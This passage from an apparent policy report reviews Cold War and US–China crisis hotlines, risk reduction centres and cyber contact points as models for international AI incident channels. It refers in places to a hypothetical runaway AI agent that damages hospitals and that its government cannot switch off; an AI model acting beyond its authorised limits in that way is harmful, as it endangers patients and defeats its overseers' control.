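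The same day also showed that Moscow could reach the American president in minutes but could not reach its own United Nations delegation as quickly. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, seems to have settled its position on a ceasefire at a session that ended at 3 a.m., but Kosygin's message went out more than ten hours later. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations was negotiating in New York on old instructions. In their hurry to update him, his superiors had a deputy foreign minister call New York on an open telephone line. The ambassador then accepted a simple ceasefire, without the Israeli withdrawal that Moscow wanted. Thompson thought the United States would probably have accepted the version with the withdrawal, and he concluded that the Russians "suffered from a communications problem."

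### A ship attacked by mistake

The episode most like an AI emergency came on 8 June, when Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. Soviet vessels were watching the fleet, and Moscow could have mistaken the flights for the start of an American intervention.

The documents collected in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* let readers follow that morning almost minute by minute. Times are in Washington time.

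| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:39 | The fleet's commander authorises his pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship |
| 10:15 | A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy to explain that the aircraft are going only to investigate |
| 10:40 | The commander orders the aircraft to return |
| 10:45 | The Pentagon receives word from Tel Aviv that Israel attacked the ship by mistake and apologises |
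| 11:00 | The official rings the embassy again to pass this on |
| 11:17 | Johnson sends the explanation to Kosygin over the hotline, and it arrives seven minutes later |
| 12:20 | Kosygin replies that he has forwarded it to President Nasser of Egypt |

Thompson called this a very successful use of the link and said that it made a big impression on the Russians. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, told the president that preventing such misreadings was one reason the link existed. The timetable suggests a more modest success, because the Soviet embassy had already known for an hour, although its report may not have reached Moscow. The message was also partly wrong by the time Johnson sent it. It described aircraft on their way to investigate, but the commander had already called them back, and it omitted that the pilots had permission to fire. There is no evidence that Johnson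 meant to mislead Kosygin. The White House probably knew less than the fleet did, as is normal in the first hours of an accident.

Kosygin's reply is the best evidence that the message had some effect. He forwarded the American explanation to Egypt, off whose coast the ship was lying, so Egypt heard it from a government it trusted more than Washington. It is unknown whether Egypt or the Soviet Union would otherwise have reacted dangerously.

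The other warning that morning gets less attention but may be the better precedent for a contact point. About two hours after the attack, an Israeli military spokesman's office told the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv that Israeli forces had hit the ship in error. The message did not go through a hotline or involve a head of government. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, was furious about the attack, but he told Israel's ambassador that the speed of this notification "may have avoided very serious consequences". The two countries were friends, though, and a government would find it harder to admit such an error to a rival.

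### The threat of 10 June

Two days later, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin used the same link to warn that the Soviet Union would take steps "including military" unless the advance stopped within hours. Thompson checked the Russian text himself to confirm that it contained those words. Richard Helms, the CIA director, remembered the White House conversation as the quietest he had ever heard in a meeting of that kind, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*.

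The equipment worked well. According to transmission times in the Office of the Historian's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Kosygin's three messages that morning took three to eight minutes to arrive. Translators then made a quick oral version, and Johnson had each message 12 to 21 minutes after Moscow sent it. His replies took 15 to 53 minutes to go out. By far the largest share of the delay came from people deciding what to say, as the designers of the text link had intended.

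Johnson answered calmly, although some of his advisers worried that a polite reply would look like a retreat. Meanwhile, an American official called in the Israeli ambassador to press for a ceasefire. McNamara suggested turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the move to Moscow immediately, and Johnson approved it. Kosygin therefore received calming messages on the teleprinter and, presumably, a more worrying report from his navy about the fleet.

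The Americans also couldn't establish what was happening in Syria. Helms tried to reach friendly governments that still had embassies in Damascus. The Americans finally learned from televised UN Security Council proceedings that Israel had accepted the ceasefire arrangements, and the national security staff put this into Johnson's next message. Tension eased as the fighting stopped.

Simon and Simon credit the outcome mainly to the level-headed American response, and think the ultimatum made a confrontation more likely. They also note a drawback of speed. A KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American diplomat over lunch that day about how the United States would react to a Soviet intervention, but the exchange of messages was over by lunchtime. If it had gone badly, the Soviet leaders would have acted without an answer that slower diplomacy might have given them.

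### Notices of accidents and rules for ships

The hotline connected two leaders but did not commit either to send anything. Two agreements in the early 1970s filled part of that gap. Both are still useful models for AI, and they work quite differently.

On 30 September 1971 the two governments signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, usually called the Accidents Measures Agreement. It lists the events that one side must report to the other:

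- An accidental, unauthorised or otherwise unexplained incident that could involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The duty applies if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war, and the weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.
- The detection of unidentified objects by a missile warning system, or signs that someone is interfering with such a system or its communications, again if this could create a risk of nuclear war.
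- A planned missile launch that will pass beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other country. This notice has to come in advance.

Urgent messages would go over the hotline. The agreement thus gave the hotline a defined use between crises and made notices mandatory that had been optional. For the first two kinds of event, though, the government that owes the notice also judges whether the risk is serious enough to require it. Only the missile launches leave little room for argument, because it is clear whether a launch crosses the border in that direction. Launch notices were also the ones that later became routine.

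The same day, the two sides also agreed to add satellite circuits to the hotline, since telegraph cables across Europe were easy to damage. Under FAS's *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, they kept the old circuits running until the new ones worked and both countries' agencies agreed to retire them. In 1984 they agreed to add image transmission, and they have since added email, chat and video. The hotline has lasted partly because someone at each end has always been responsible for replacing its equipment.

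The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with a different danger, collisions between American and Soviet warships and aircraft. They routinely followed each other at close range, and a captain trying to show nerve could cause a collision before leaders had time to call each other. The agreement therefore required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions with agreed codes, and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. It did not limit how many ships either navy could have or, for the most part, where they could sail.

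Its second innovation was a yearly meeting at which officers of the two navies reviewed what had happened since the last one. Between meetings, the naval attachés passed on reports of incidents. Complaints about a particular captain therefore stayed with people who understood seamanship, rather than going to foreign ministers who might have used them in other disputes. Each side also knew its counterparts by name. The sources of trouble all remained, but the two navies now had a regular forum for discussing them.

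### The risk reduction centres

By the early 1980s, relations between Washington and Moscow were bad again, and the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner thought the hotline and a set of notices were not enough. Warner had signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement as secretary of the navy. The two senators led a working group whose 1983 interim report proposed a nuclear risk reduction centre in each country. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the group wanted the centres to keep "a 24 hour watch" on anything that might lead to a nuclear incident, and to have a broad role in preventing and managing crises.

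In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up centres with a narrow role, sending and receiving notifications. Their first task was to take over the missile launch notices already required by the agreements of 1971 and 1972. According to the State Department, President Reagan's directive of February 1988 tied the American centre to existing and future arms control and confidence-building agreements. The hotline remained the channel for leaders in a crisis.

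The centres may have lasted because their role was so modest. Passing on notices gave them work every day and gave others little reason to resent them. An office meant to manage crises would have competed with the White House and the Kremlin for authority, and would have had little to do in quiet years.

The American centre opened on 1 April 1988 in the State Department's main building, with a single link. By October 2012 it was exchanging messages with more than 55 governments, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff it around the clock, all year. According to the State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, they handle six languages, and their partners include Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan and the members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe.

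The agreement behind a notification generally fixes what the message must contain and in what order. An officer on watch receives it, translates it using software and passes it to the departments that need it. Standard layouts speed up translation and make a slip like "Comrade Kosygin" less likely. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes manuals of standard procedures, which support staff update with other American agencies whenever requirements or international practices change. The officer therefore doesn't have to decide whether a message deserves attention or who should handle it.

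The link also survived the breakup of the Soviet Union in 1991, when Russia took over the Soviet end. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the centres now serve 13 treaties and agreements on nuclear, conventional, chemical and cyber matters. Messages about cyber incidents are a late and small addition.

### What still flows

For most of this period, most of the work came from arms control. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required the two countries to exchange data regularly and notify each other about the number and status of their missiles and bombers, according to NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit. TIME reported that the American centre received more than 1,000 messages a year from Russia, the vast majority under that treaty. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the daily updates stopped, leaving only occasional notices of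 ballistic missile launches.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally, but the United States did not respond, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The centres had already stopped exchanging notifications under the treaty three years earlier, but its expiry removed the legal basis for resuming them.

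The launch notices fall under a separate 1988 agreement, which New START's expiry in February 2026 did not affect. They are therefore the messages most likely still to pass between Washington and Moscow, though TIME's account describes 2023 and there is little public evidence of what Russia has sent since the expiry. The American centre does more with its other partners. In December 2024 its work still included notices on conventional forces, the destruction of chemical weapons and cyber incidents, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC) at the Department of State* (Gamberini, 2024).

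Russia had not closed its own centre. A State Department official told TIME that day-to-day communication between the two offices continued unabated after the suspension. The staff therefore stayed in contact even when they had few notices to exchange. Keeping such an office open costs little, and shutting it would send an alarming message.

The American centre is almost four decades old, but its legal basis is less secure than its age suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* points out that neither the hotline nor the centres arose from a formal treaty. A bill summarised in Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center within the Department* would establish the centre in law within the State Department. It would also require the centre to run a 24-hour communications centre and report directly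 to an under secretary. The bill's supporters evidently still see a need to protect the centre.

### Did the links prevent escalation?

Governments clearly used these links, but it is very hard to show that doing so prevented a war. Ruhl says this is because most crisis communications are classified and nobody can rerun history without the hotline. Simon and Simon count 11 episodes in which one side or the other used it during the Cold War, but only the messages of June 1967 are readily accessible to scholars. Arguments about the hotline's effect therefore rely mostly on that case.

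Johnson told Kosygin two weeks after the Six-Day War that their exchange had helped to "alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon think the record supports him only in part, and that seems fair. Two of the messages, Johnson's complaint about the Soviet press and his explanation of the flights to the Liberty, changed what the Soviet government did, but neither shows that a war between the superpowers would otherwise have followed. On 10 June, when the danger was greatest, the hotline carried both the Soviet threat and the American replies, but Israel's halt, American pressure on Israel and the movement of the fleet also made such a war less likely. Separating these causes would require Soviet records of how the Politburo interpreted Johnson's replies, and Simon and Simon doubt that reliable ones exist.

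There is even less evidence of what the later agreements achieved. The centres exchanged a thousand messages a year, which shows only that they were busy. The messages may have prevented some false alarms, since a radar operator who has been told about a test launch has less reason to be frightened by it, but a false alarm that never happened leaves no record. Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, said in 2001 that the centre had quietly helped "us avoid shattering the earth", but nobody can check that claim. Fewer dangerous encounters between the two navies after 1972 would be better evidence, but relations between their governments were also improving at the time.

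The case for such links therefore rests more on their low cost and a plausible account of how they help than on proven results. They let a government explain itself within minutes if it wants to, but they don't stop it from threatening, stalling or keeping quiet, all of which the Soviet Union did within a month in 1967.

### What is different about AI

Governments owned everything the Cold War agreements covered. Warheads, warships and early-warning radars were under a chain of command headed by the leader who used the hotline. Even so, Johnson's message about the Liberty was out of date when he sent it. By contrast, private companies build and run most of the AI systems that matter. In the hospital case, the government that owes the warning may have no engineer who has seen the agent's code and no authority to order the company to switch the agent off. Its message would summarize what the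 company had chosen to tell it, perhaps after legal review.

This affects each layer differently. Governments could copy the leaders' link almost as it stands, since a president can always pass on what a company has said. The duty in the 1971 agreement would be harder to fulfill, because it would depend on companies reporting their accidents first. The navies' annual review would be the hardest to copy. Naval officers on both sides worked for their governments and shared a profession, but the people who know why an AI agent misbehaved work for firms that compete with each other, may face lawsuits over the incident, and regard the details as trade secrets.

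Missile notices were also easy to check. Each side could watch for the launch with its own satellites and radars, so every accurate notice gave it a little more reason to trust the next. But a company's failed AI experiment may leave nothing a foreign government can observe.

The nuclear risk reduction centres stayed in practice because treaties gave them messages to send, the largest share of which came from a treaty that limited weapons. AI contact points appeal to Washington and Beijing precisely because they impose no limits, so they would also lack the messages that such limits generate. A contact point that only handles emergencies could resemble the hotline between 1963 and 1967, when it carried only test messages and New Year greetings. An AI centre on the nuclear model would need routine work as well.

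The Russian experience is mildly encouraging. When relations collapsed, the notices tied to weapons limits stopped, but the launch notices, which were not tied to such limits, continued at least for a time. Each side presumably kept sending them so that the other would not mistake a test for an attack. An AI equivalent would need an event that both governments can recognise, that happens fairly often, and that each would rather explain than leave the other to guess about. Ruhl suggests announcing large training runs in advance, and these happen often enough. But companies conduct them, so an American firm would have to give its government the date and scale of its next run before officials could tell Beijing.

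## Why have US–China crisis lines gone unanswered?

The United States and China already have two emergency lines, one between their presidents and one between their defence ministries. In several crises since 1999, American officials tried for hours or days before anyone in Beijing would talk to them. Chinese officials generally can't speak until the leadership has settled its position, and the leadership has repeatedly withheld contact to show anger. The delays came from these practices, not from the equipment, so installing new equipment for an AI channel between the same two governments would not prevent them.

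### How the lines work

Bill Clinton announced the leaders' hotline in October 1997, at a press conference with the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin (White House, *President Clinton and President Jiang Zemin Joint Press Conference, 1997*). The two foreign ministers concluded the arrangement the following April. Clinton first used the line that May, after India tested nuclear weapons. *Clinton to China*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Jiang, working late, talked with him for 40 minutes about South Asia. A Chinese president could therefore come to the phone quickly, at least in a crisis that was not between China and the United States.

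The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which the US and Chinese defence ministers signed in January 1998, sets up meetings rather than a phone line. Officers discuss close encounters between their ships and aircraft, much as the American and Soviet navies did under their 1972 agreement. Generals lead an annual meeting, there are also working groups, and the two militaries usually meet twice a year, according to UDN.

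The Defense Telephone Link took longer to negotiate. President George W. Bush raised it with Hu Jintao in September 2007, and the Pentagon announced a formal agreement in February 2008 (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). That April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the first call, congratulating his Chinese counterpart on a promotion (Pentagon account in DVIDS, *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008). Video followed in 2015, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), a history of these lines. The two countries also have a cybercrime hotline, agreed in 2015.

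To use the defence link, one ministry sends the other a written proposal that names the official who wants to talk and the official they want to reach, gives a reason, and suggests a time and an alternative. Elmgren and Koh cite 48 hours' notice, but under a 2015 annex on crisis notification, published by the USC US-China Institute, either side may request a call without notice during a crisis. If the official is unavailable, the ministries may propose someone else.

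Even with the exception, the link is slow. The ministry that receives a request has 24 hours to answer it in writing, and the annex sets no firm deadline for the call itself, which should take place "preferably within 48 hours". In the hospital case, a reply could meet the 24-hour deadline and still come too late. The mechanism is also voluntary, so a ministry can follow the procedure and still refuse the call, as long as it does so in writing within a day.

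### From Belgrade to the balloon

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Clinton tried to reach Jiang that weekend to tell him the bombing was a mistake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). Jiang did not take a call for about a week. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), says the two spoke on the night of 14 May at Clinton's request. By then Clinton had apologised in public, written to Jiang and signed a condolence book in front of the Chinese ambassador, so his apology had already reached Beijing by other routes. Before the call, China had suspended high-level military exchanges, postponed talks on arms control and broken off a dialogue on human rights, according to another account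 by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001*. It is unclear whether anyone tried the leaders' hotline. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on it went unanswered, but *Another “Hotline” with China Isn’t the Answer* (Morris and Marcrum, 2022) says it was not used.

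The first-hand accounts describe ordinary diplomatic calls. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, sought a meeting at the Chinese foreign ministry as soon as he heard of the collision, but it was a Sunday morning and "there was no one home", according to an embassy recollection in an ADST oral history (2016). Freeman and McFarland say the ministry took 12 hours to answer him. Morris and Marcrum say the silence lasted 24 hours and quote another embassy official, John Keefe, who called it "the day of phone calls not returned".

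Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, finally got through to her Chinese counterpart, who was travelling in Argentina, by having the Argentines take a phone to him at a barbecue. In her account, quoted in Geographical, she implored him to tell his leaders to take the American call. It still took days to free the crew. An American participant told The Wire China that China's leaders needed a period of public mourning for the pilot, and that White House staff kept ringing to ask how long it would last. The crew went home after Washington sent a letter in which it twice said it was "very sorry".

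The August 2022 crisis began without an accident, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, and Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, both failed to reach their Chinese counterparts, according to Freeman and McFarland. Beijing suspended military communication in protest, according to *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* in Diário de Notícias. Elmgren and Koh write, more precisely, that China never formally suspended the defence link but made it unusable in practice by cancelling several military dialogues around it. The two governments would have had less to explain in a call than in 1999 or 2001, because each already knew what the other intended and objected to it.

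Biden and Xi met that November and agreed to resume some of the dialogues. Then, in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Within hours, Austin asked to speak to China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe, over the crisis line, but Wei declined, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). China's defence ministry later said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Washington had also reduced contact by cancelling Secretary of State Antony Blinken's visit to Beijing. Biden and Xi did not agree to restore military contacts until they met again in November 2023.

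Washington said the balloon was spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian balloon for weather research. If Beijing's account is true, this is the closest of the four cases to a runaway AI agent, because civilian equipment had ended up over another country, which needed help from the government that knew most about it. As far as is publicly known, Chinese officials did not use the defence link to explain the balloon while it was still in the air.

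### Who may speak

One explanation is that the people near the phone have no authority to talk, and a duty officer is much safer letting it ring. Morris and Marcrum argue that even senior officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, can't speak to a foreign military in a crisis until the Communist Party's civilian leaders have approved what they will say. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who deals directly with a foreign government risks being accused of foreign influence.

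The best evidence comes from Americans who used the link. David Sedney, who negotiated it for the Pentagon, said in the Fortune article that Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When the Americans raised anything more sensitive, the staff would promise to check with their leadership and call back, and then "nothing would happen". Kristen Gunness was advising the head of the US Navy in March 2009 when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. When the Americans called, "No one answered. It just rang," she said. The two militaries did not talk until about 24 hours later. By contrast, Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin used the Washington–Moscow hotline within hours of the start of the Six-Day War in 1967.

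Lack of authority explains the 2001 and 2009 cases well. It explains the balloon case less well, because Wei did respond, by declining. It also can't fully explain 1999, when Clinton was calling Jiang, the most powerful man in China, although Jiang may have needed to agree on a position with his colleagues first.

If authority is the main obstacle, governments should be able to design around it. Freeman and McFarland take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text link that lets the receiver acknowledge a message without formally replying. A junior official could then confirm that a warning had arrived without having to comment on it. In the hospital case, the company's government would know that its explanation had arrived, but if the hospital's government was asking the questions, it would still get no answers.

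### Withholding contact

Better design would do little if the leadership itself refuses to answer. Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the region, told senators in February 2023 that China opens and closes channels to show pleasure or displeasure with the United States. He was hardly neutral, but China's own statements support him. In 1999 its foreign ministry announced that China was suspending military exchanges as part of its response to the bombing. In 2023 its defence ministry complained that shooting down the balloon had "seriously violated international norms", and said it refused the call because of the poor atmosphere. China did not blame procedure or the absence of an official in either statement.

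The practice continued after contacts resumed. In November 2024 China's defence minister declined to meet Austin, the first break in the talks in a year, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024).

Freeman and McFarland observe that Beijing tends to negotiate about crisis communication soon after a crisis. The leaders' hotline followed the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan, when China fired missiles near the island and the United States sent two naval battle groups. In 2014, after Washington indicted Chinese hackers and China left a joint cybersecurity group, the two countries agreed to notify each other of major military activities and adopted rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. China thus uses talks about channels as one way to repair relations. Beijing therefore loses little by suspending a channel, because it can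 later offer to restore it and get diplomatic credit for doing so. This also means that the more Washington says it values the AI channel, the more useful suspending it becomes to Beijing.

Morris and Marcrum go further and argue that Beijing sees a crisis as a chance to gain leverage. They quote the PLA's 2020 textbook *Science of Military Strategy*, which advises officers to "carefully design the way, channel, timing, and degree of information release". That passage alone proves little, because it also calls for "necessary information transparency" and most governments are careful about what they tell a rival. A later passage is more worrying because it recommends that, if deterrence fails, the military should consider fighting a small battle to stop the crisis from escalating. An officer following that advice might think an early, frank phone call would give up pressure too soon.

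Elmgren and Koh would put the AI channel in civilian agencies, partly because they expect political disputes to disrupt military links more easily than civilian ones. But in 1999 and 2001, it was civilian leaders and diplomats who did not answer.

### Do crisis lines license risky operations?

The remaining explanation is that Beijing thinks a crisis line mainly helps the United States, by making American reconnaissance flights and naval patrols near China less risky. Freeman and McFarland call this seeing crisis lines as "seatbelts for speeders". Washington treats these operations as lawful and routine and wants a way to handle any accident, while Beijing wants them to stop.

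They attribute the view to Chinese leaders based on expert assessments. Chinese sources come close to stating it. The *Science of Military Strategy* says that smart crisis management means avoiding unfavourable crises rather than being able to intervene once one has broken out. Morris and Marcrum take this to mean that the United States should remove the cause by changing what its forces do. According to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026), China's military agreed in a statement on the May 2026 maritime talks that communication helps avoid miscalculation, but objected to "close-in reconnaissance" and to the use of freedom of navigation as a pretext.

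Chinese scholars also attribute China's caution to its being the weaker side. Hu Bo of Peking University, whom Freeman and McFarland paraphrase, contends that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is not yet strong enough to be as open as the United States about such mechanisms. They also quote Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, who argues that Beijing puts building and concealing its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. Both scholars' concern is that frank communication harms the weaker side more, not that hotlines encourage recklessness. The same concern might make China reluctant to describe a failure in one of its AI models.

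The argument about risk-taking is coherent but hard to support with evidence. American patrols have continued through two decades of unanswered calls, so they don't seem to depend on a reliable line. And if Beijing thought that every safety arrangement encouraged the Americans, it would have had little reason to accept the 2014 rules on encounters or keep reviewing them every year. Not everyone in its military holds that view. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, has pointed to the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model for managing risks with the United States, according to Ruhl. But Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy in Biden's White House, wrote in October 2025 that China has resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road", in a passage quoted by The Watch. The 2014 rules are indeed non-binding.

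The argument would be strongest for AI systems used on patrols. In Ruhl's example of a stray American drone in the South China Sea, Beijing would probably object to the drone being there at all, and a prompt call might only confirm that objection.

### Calls that got through

The best-known success came in autumn 2020, after American officials learned that the PLA feared an attack before the US presidential election. Milley reportedly used the defence link to tell his counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." Freeman and McFarland give part of the credit to unofficial meetings between former officials and scholars, which had conveyed China's fears to the Pentagon. The two militaries also held the first session of a Crisis Communications Working Group that October, according to the South China Morning Post's *China-US tension*.

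Freeman and McFarland compare this call with the refusal over the balloon. In 2020 China thought American military action might be imminent and wanted to know what the United States intended. In 2023 the United States had already acted, and China was angry. Belgrade fits the same pattern. Clinton had an important explanation to give, but three people were already dead and Chinese officials were publicly calling the attack deliberate. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that China would be more likely to listen to an American warning about a runaway agent before any Chinese hospital had closed than after.

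The maritime talks are the other piece of counter-evidence. Godek and Elmgren treat them as proof that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue about shared risks if it is regular, narrow and useful to both. The talks have run since 1998. China cancelled them, along with others, after Pelosi's visit, but they later resumed. An older precedent dates from the 1950s, when the United States did not recognise the Chinese government but the two countries began low-profile talks that continued until Henry Kissinger's visit in 1971. Freeman and McFarland say these meetings were reportedly little more than "structured shouting matches", yet credit them with reducing the risk of war at several points.

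These examples support the planned AI dialogue more than the incident channel. A government can spend weeks preparing for a scheduled meeting, agree on its position and send officials with approved remarks, so the problem of authority doesn't arise. An emergency call leaves no time for that preparation. The survival of the maritime talks therefore shows that both sides find them worth restarting, but it is weak evidence of whether either would answer an emergency call.

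### The lines in late 2026

Military contacts are now broader than at any time since Pelosi's visit. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, said he and his Chinese counterpart, Dong Jun, had agreed to set up military channels "to deconflict and de-escalate", according to TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions*. Hegseth went to Beijing with Trump in May 2026. The general commanding Chinese forces facing Taiwan has since met Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander for the Indo-Pacific, in Canada. Talks between commanders have also resumed after a two-year freeze.

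Officials from the two militaries discussed "additional channels" for crisis management in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Pentagon calls the officials' working group annual, but China counts this meeting as the fourth, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If the count starts in October 2020, the group has met four times in six years. The two militaries' maritime safety talks took place on schedule from 18 to 20 November, overlapping with the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and the two sides agreed on topics for 2027.

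Xi himself also called for "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" at the three-way summit with Trump and Putin, according to Global Times. Beijing announced the planned memorandum on the subject in September, while the American texts from the summit did not mention it, according to Diário de Notícias. In early December the memorandum was still unfinished. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that differing views within the American administration had slowed progress, so this time Beijing is not solely responsible for the delay. Neither government has said whether the new text would shorten the 24 hours that the 2015 annex allows for a reply.

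## What have contact points for cyber incidents achieved?

Since 2013, governments have built several networks of contacts for cyber incidents, and most governments now belong to at least one. The contacts usually answer when someone tests them, but very few cases of rivals using them in a crisis are publicly known. The clearest is an American message to Moscow in October 2016, and it is hard to tell whether the message changed anything.

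### Why cyber incidents are the closest precedent

It is harder to identify who is behind a cyber intrusion than which ships were in a collision, because an intrusion leaves only digital traces, which the intruder can fake. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) describes how intruders send their commands through hijacked machines, reuse another group's code, or plant words in a foreign language to frame someone else. Sometimes one group secretly exploits another's intrusion, so even a correct trace can lead to the wrong party. Governments also hire outsiders whom they can disown. Working out who is responsible therefore takes a long time, and some governments keep the answer to themselves to avoid revealing what they can detect.

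Even a government that knows who broke in may not know why. States often set up access to a rival's systems long before any conflict, and Pleil notes that this is hard to distinguish from ordinary spying. Malware can also escape its makers' control, as NotPetya did in 2017, when it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Like the runaway agent in the hospital case, it did damage in places nobody seems to have chosen as targets.

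Private companies often hold the evidence of a cyber incident, so a contact point depends on their reports, as one for AI would. The International Chamber of Commerce told a UN meeting in July 2026 that businesses are often the first to identify new cyber risks, according to a United Nations transcript. The chamber was asking for a larger role in the talks, but its claim is plausible because companies run much of the world's digital infrastructure.

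The record of contact points in cyber incidents may make them look less useful than they would be after a real AI accident. A government that receives a question about a cyber intrusion may have ordered it, or may tolerate the people who did it. If so, it has good reason to be evasive. In the hospital case, the company's government ordered nothing and wants to say so.

### The US–Russian arrangement of 2013

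In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced an arrangement with three layers, which a White House fact sheet described in detail.

The lowest layer connected the two countries' computer emergency response teams, which help organisations deal with intrusions and warn others about them. The American team was part of the Department of Homeland Security. The teams would regularly exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from each other's territory, so that each could protect its own critical systems. This was routine work that didn't require either team to accuse the other's government.

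At a higher level, the United States and Russia extended the role of their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which already exchanged missile notices, to cover cyber incidents. Either government could use the link between the centres to ask formally about a cyber incident "of national concern". Staff on duty at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow would pass the question to the authorities that could answer it. This gave both governments a round-the-clock service without opening a new office.

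A secure voice line between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council would be used in crises that senior officials had to manage themselves. It would be part of the leaders' existing hotline system. The designers of the 1963 hotline had avoided voice for fear of misunderstandings, but these are probably less likely between two officials who know the subject, and a technical emergency requires many quick questions.

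The three layers were at different stages. According to the presidents' joint statement (White House, 2013), the two governments had "established" the exchange between response teams and "authorized" the use of the centres, but had only "directed" officials to set up the line between the White House and the Kremlin.

Obama and Putin also created a working group on cyber threats under a commission that the two governments already ran. The White House said that putting the 2013 measures into practice was a key part of the discussion at one of the group's meetings. The United States suspended the commission's work in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, but the risk reduction centres stayed open.

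### The message of October 2016

Two years later, the United States used the link over a real incident. On 7 October 2016, the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of directing the theft and release of emails from American political organisations, including the Democratic Party. Intruders had also probed the election systems of several states. On 31 October, eight days before the presidential election, the administration sent Moscow a message through the risk reduction centres. American news organisations reported this in the following weeks, citing unnamed officials who said it was the first time the link had carried a message about a major cyber incident. The message was written and went from one office to the other, although some reports called the link the red phone.

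The officials said Washington had used the message to tell Russia to stop interfering in the election, and they called the Russian reply noncommittal. They also said Washington chose the channel to show how seriously it took the matter.

The 2013 fact sheet had described the link as a way for one government to ask about an incident before it misjudged the other. But by the end of October Washington had already named the culprit in public, and it used the link to deliver a warning. An ambassador could also have delivered it, though the centres offered speed, a written record and perhaps some added weight.

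No cyberattack disrupted the voting on 8 November. This is weak evidence that the message worked, because Obama had already confronted Putin in person in September and Russia may never have planned to tamper with the count. The stolen emails were already public by then. The episode does show that the link still worked when relations were very bad, and that someone in Moscow replied. By contrast, American officials couldn't get even a noncommittal conversation over the Chinese defence link during the balloon crisis of 2023.

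### The US–China hotline of 2015

The United States and China agreed to set up a cyber hotline when Xi visited Obama in September 2015. The main cyber agreement from the visit was that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity, and their ministers were to meet twice a year to review the responses. If a request ran into trouble, a senior official could use the hotline to raise it with a counterpart.

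The line between the United States and China was therefore more a way to follow up on police requests than an emergency line. If American investigators asked China for the records of a server used in a fraud and heard nothing for a month, a more senior American official could call to ask why. The two governments were free to discuss more urgent matters, but the agreement did not cover military cyber operations or ordinary espionage, which were more likely to cause a crisis between them.

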